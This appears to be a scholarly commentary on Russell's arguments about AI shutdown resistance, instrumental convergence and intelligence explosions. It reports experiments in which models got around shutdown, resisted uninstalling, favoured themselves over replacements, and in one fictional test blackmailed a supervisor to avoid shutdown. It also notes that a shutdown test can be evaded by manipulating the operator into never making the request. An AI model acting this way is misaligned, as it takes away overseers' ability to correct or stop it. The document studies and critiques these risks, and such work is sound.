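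An essay on the website Human Progress suggests giving machines only conditional goals, such as doing a task for as long as they are running and have no new instructions. This would block the second step of the coffee argument, because being switched off would no longer count as failing. The essay also notes that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. But chess programs have no information about their power supply, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a machine with that information would act.

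AI researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up the 2019 exchange by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing value misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. In the off-switch game, which he and his colleagues published in 2017, a person's decision to switch the machine off is evidence that its plan is bad for them, so the machine has a reason to let them.

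### How many objectives lead to resistance?

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that the participants should have been discussing the probability that seeking power is the best way for a machine to achieve its objectives, given what people believe those objectives might be.

Turner and colleagues had proved a related theorem in 2021, which Thorstad sets out in detail. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. Its power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Suppose the futures available from state A include a copy of all those available from state B, after some states are relabelled. Then, whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, if we reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many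 arrangements give A more power than B as give B more power than A. A second theorem gives a similar result for which action is optimal. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so it usually comes out worse in such comparisons. For example, if a machine can end up in any one of four states, including off, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, being off is best in only 6 of the 24 possible arrangements.

The theorem counts arrangements of rewards without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one. To illustrate this, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever. The theorem then implies that most arrangements favour going to Dreamland. But if a sensible machine would treat Dreamland much like being off, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do. Turner and colleagues also conjectured,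 but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) added training to a similar model by assuming that a machine is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a machine that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never seen one. Training on some situations constrains behaviour in others, though imperfectly.

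The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion in a draft of *Instrumental Divergence*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that rationality would then bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

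Gallow's result is a serious problem for anyone who infers danger from complete ignorance of a machine's goals, and it counts against Russell's phrase "more or less any definite objective" if he meant it literally. It weakens the coffee argument less, because people build machines to do particular tasks rather than choosing objectives at random, and most tasks require the machine to keep running until it has finished. Even the milk-fetching agent would have a reason to stop someone from switching it off before it reached the shop.

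### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

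Money helps with most people's goals, and most people try to earn some. Very few rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The coffee argument supports the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also supports the claim that a machine would act on that reason at people's expense, if the machine cares about nothing except its task. It does not show that anyone will build a machine misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

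Russell has to get that premise from the King Midas problem. The coffee argument adds a reason why people might be unable to correct an incomplete objective once the machine is running. Thorstad thinks this reason is weaker than it looks, because a request to stop can change what an agent prefers to do. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. This would work with a machine only if it cared about people's wishes. Experimenters have begun to test whether current models comply with requests to stop.

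### Shutdown experiments

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reports, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and continued between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over all others.

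In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined an earlier version of this test. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions and counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, including when the model tried to save its answers first.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
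| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. This seems right for their test, since a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when threatened with replacement, and the threat made no difference.

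But Gemini behaved as Russell's coffee argument predicts, and Russell never claimed that machines would have a survival drive. He argued that a machine will resist shutdown in order to finish its task and will have no reason to resist afterwards. One commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point. Another replied that the results fit narrow instrumental reasoning about the task at hand and are not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The results also support LeCun's position, because one clear sentence was a sufficient safeguard.

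The results of later tests are harder to explain by unclear instructions alone. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents that acted to preserve themselves cited their own fate in 37 percent of cases, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. When the stakes were lowered, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent of all runs, but those in which they cited the task stayed at 12 percent. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, and in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

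In the same study, agents resisted a cost cut in 51 percent of runs when it would remove the agent, and in 64 percent when it would remove an ordinary tool. Much of the behaviour may therefore be reluctance to lose something useful, which suggests caution about calling it "self-preservation". The cases where agents cited their own fate fit Russell's later conjecture about human text better than they fit the coffee argument, though a model's stated reasons are not proof of its motives.

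*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models decide whether one model should replace another. Models in the role of the existing system tended to favour themselves when the newcomer was only slightly better, but less so as its advantage grew. In the role of the newcomer, most favoured the replacement if it was at all better. This is evidence of bias, but not necessarily of an instrumental goal, because a model can favour itself without doing so to achieve something else.

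In the best-known case, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, and the model threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The Human Progress essay attributes this to role-play because the scenario pointed so heavily towards blackmail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise objects that harmful action was the only way the model could preserve its goal. It counts this study and one other as weak evidence of self-preservation, and notes that neither tested whether models acquire resources or act long in advance to prevent a shutdown. Russell's extension of the coffee argument to acquiring money and computing power therefore has much less experimental support than the original argument.

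It is also difficult to detect when an agent prevents a shutdown request from being made. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of agents' work into shutdown tests, checks whether an agent complies once it receives a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would therefore get a perfect score.

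## Intelligence explosions: whether there would be time to correct mistakes

If a machine resisted shutdown but was not yet very powerful, people could learn from the mistake and build the next one differently. The last part of Russell's chapter (pp. 142–144) is about intelligence explosions, which could take this chance away.

### Good's argument and its condition

I. J. Good was a mathematician who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, breaking German codes. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

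1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him usually leave out that condition, as Russell complains and Gizmodo had noted before him. The omission turns the passage into a promise that machines will do all the inventing, when Good made that promise depend on keeping the machine under control, and expected the machine itself to work out how.

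The weakest step in the argument is from one improvement to a long series of them. A machine that is better than people at designing machines might not be good enough to improve much on its own design. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Russell sees no obvious way to prove it.

Russell does strengthen Good's argument in another way, by adding that the machine probably would improve itself, since better hardware and software would help it achieve its objective (p. 143). Good says only that it could. The machine's motive matters less now that developers themselves give AI the work of improving AI. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

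### Diminishing returns

Russell compares an intelligence explosion to a chemical explosion, in which each molecular reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other reaction. But if each improvement makes the next one harder, the process may peter out. In a note (p. 312), he imagines a 16 percent improvement that produces a machine capable of an 8 percent improvement, which leads to a 4 percent improvement, and so on. Multiplied together, these gains level off at about 36 percent above the starting intelligence.

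The table compares this with two other patterns, starting from an intelligence of 1.

| Gain in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, 8%, 4%, halving each time | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 16% of the original level | 1.80 | 2.60 | 17 |
| 16% of the current level | 2.10 | 4.41 | 2.8 million |

In the first two rows, each gain is a smaller percentage than the one before, but progress levels off only in the first row. Shrinking gains lead to a ceiling only if they shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, as with 16 + 8 + 4 and so on, which never exceeds 32.

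The time each round takes matters just as much for control. At one round a year, with a constant gain of 16 percent per round, people would have a decade to adjust to a 4.4-fold increase. But if the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all hundred rounds would be over within two years. The numbers are only illustrative, because Russell doubts that anyone could measure general intelligence on a linear scale.

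In reply to the diminishing-returns scenario, Russell argues that if a superhuman machine struggles to improve itself further, people will reach that point even sooner, so they won't be able to create superintelligence either (p. 143). He considers betting against human ingenuity a losing strategy.

This reply is about how far progress can go, not how fast it comes. Someone who expects fifty years of slow improvement can agree that machines will be better researchers than people throughout, and still expect to have fifty years to correct mistakes. The reply also doesn't show that people would stop making progress before machines do. A program confined to a fixed set of computers might use up all the available software improvements while its owners went on building more chips.

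People could have a control problem even if self-improvement stalled without an explosion, because the machine in Russell's example is already superhuman before it stalls.

### What an explosion adds to Russell's case

Russell notes that people often cite the intelligence explosion as the main source of risk from AI, because it would leave so little time to solve the control problem. His arguments earlier in the chapter do not depend on it. A machine with an incomplete objective can do harm however long it took to build, and the machine sent to fetch coffee has the same reason to disable its off switch.

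In an intelligence explosion, people would not have time for the usual remedy of noticing the harm and revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that revision works assumes that the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same concern to laws and institutions, and predicts that by default there will be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

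Russell therefore argues that people would need to know, before the explosion began, how to control machines only slightly more intelligent than humans, and in particular how to stop those machines from improving themselves (p. 144).

But an explosion could speed up research on control too. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the explosion. This is very close to Good's condition and has the same difficulty, because people would have to rely on advice from machines they did not yet know how to control. It could still work if the early machines were trustworthy, or if checking a solution were much easier than finding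 one.

Christiano also wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence partway through the intelligence explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

### Bostrom's takeoff

Russell describes an explosion over "just days or weeks" as Bostrom's hard takeoff scenario (p. 144). In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and classes takeoffs as fast, moderate or slow. According to Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An explosion over days is therefore fast in Bostrom's terms, and one over several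 weeks falls between fast and moderate. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, so his view allows for a takeoff lasting years as well as one lasting days.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary, gives his equation for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress. Suppose the machine does all the work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows by a constant percentage, as in the last row of the table. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by a constant amount, as in the middle row. For progress to level off, recalcitrance must rise without limit as the machine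 approaches some ceiling.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found the case for a faster takeoff weak. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance mainly because a new system might find spare hardware and a large store of ready-made content. The commenter replied that these were one-off gains that developers had probably already used up. A faster takeoff would then depend mostly on a huge rise in optimisation power, first from people and then from the machine.

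Bostrom also argues that a fast takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three days, the leader has a superintelligent machine long before the rival's takeoff begins, but if it lasts five years, the rival remains close behind. Russell says that a superintelligent machine with a conflicting goal "gets what it wants and you don't" (p. 140). Bostrom's argument gives one reason to expect this, but only if takeoff is fast and the leading projects have not agreed to collaborate.

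### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires implausibly fast growth over a long period. Good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a single bottleneck can hold back a process even when every other part speeds up. He wrote before the developments of 2026, which give researchers some figures to debate.

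OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, where lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

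This could be an early sign of an explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits OpenAI's Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

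The measure is also narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Two broader measures of capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests, but has not established, that the gap between these measures and perplexity arises because models differ in how well they use additional output.

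In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

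Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. All the forecasters now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The METR report was their biggest single source of evidence, so the forecast is quite sensitive to METR's guess about the cause.

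The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, disputes that guess. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same once, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

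In a sustained explosion, the speed-up itself should keep growing. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May 2026, compared with 1.7 in November. If both figures are right, they are better evidence of feedback than a single doubling would be. But they cover only six months, and Thorstad's objection is about whether such growth can last.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is doubtful for similar reasons. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records his exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors. Erdil defines a software-only singularity as a feedback loop in which AI systems make ever more efficient use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. The loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and might fit ten years of progress into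 six months. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of this happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Even Erdil's estimate supports Russell's deadline, because a 10 percent chance of losing the time to correct mistakes is a good reason to work on control beforehand. Kaplan (2026), writing for the AI developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, similarly says that uncertainty about alignment makes it necessary to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

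### Retreat, denial, mitigation and resignation

Russell sees four possible responses to the prospect of an intelligence explosion (p. 144). People can retreat from AI research, deny that there is a risk, mitigate the risk by designing systems that necessarily remain under human control, or resign themselves to ceding the future to machines. He has already argued that retreat is unlikely and hard to bring about, and he leaves denial and mitigation to the rest of the book.

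Russell considers resignation the worst response. It often comes with the idea that more intelligent machines somehow deserve to inherit the planet. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, imagined a cyberspace full of "unhuman superminds" whose affairs are as far beyond human concerns as human affairs are beyond those of bacteria. Russell answers that value, for humans, is defined primarily by conscious human experience, so if there are no humans, and no other conscious beings whose experience matters to people, nothing of value is happening.

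This is a good answer to Moravec if the superminds are not conscious. If they are, and if people would care about their experiences, then under Russell's wording their world could have value. The answer also doesn't address a future in which people survive and live pleasantly but no longer decide anything important. Russell's objection to that future has to come from the gorilla problem, which concerns autonomy as well as survival.

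The dispute of November 2026 was about a future of this kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke against losing human control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control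 of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

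The distinction is reasonable, since a passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go. It is hardest to maintain in AI research, where a system that completes the task of building its successor also helps determine what later machines will be like. Amodei also treats this case differently, warning that if AI builds new generations of frontier models too autonomously, their capabilities could advance faster than people can control. He wants meaningful human supervision to continue.
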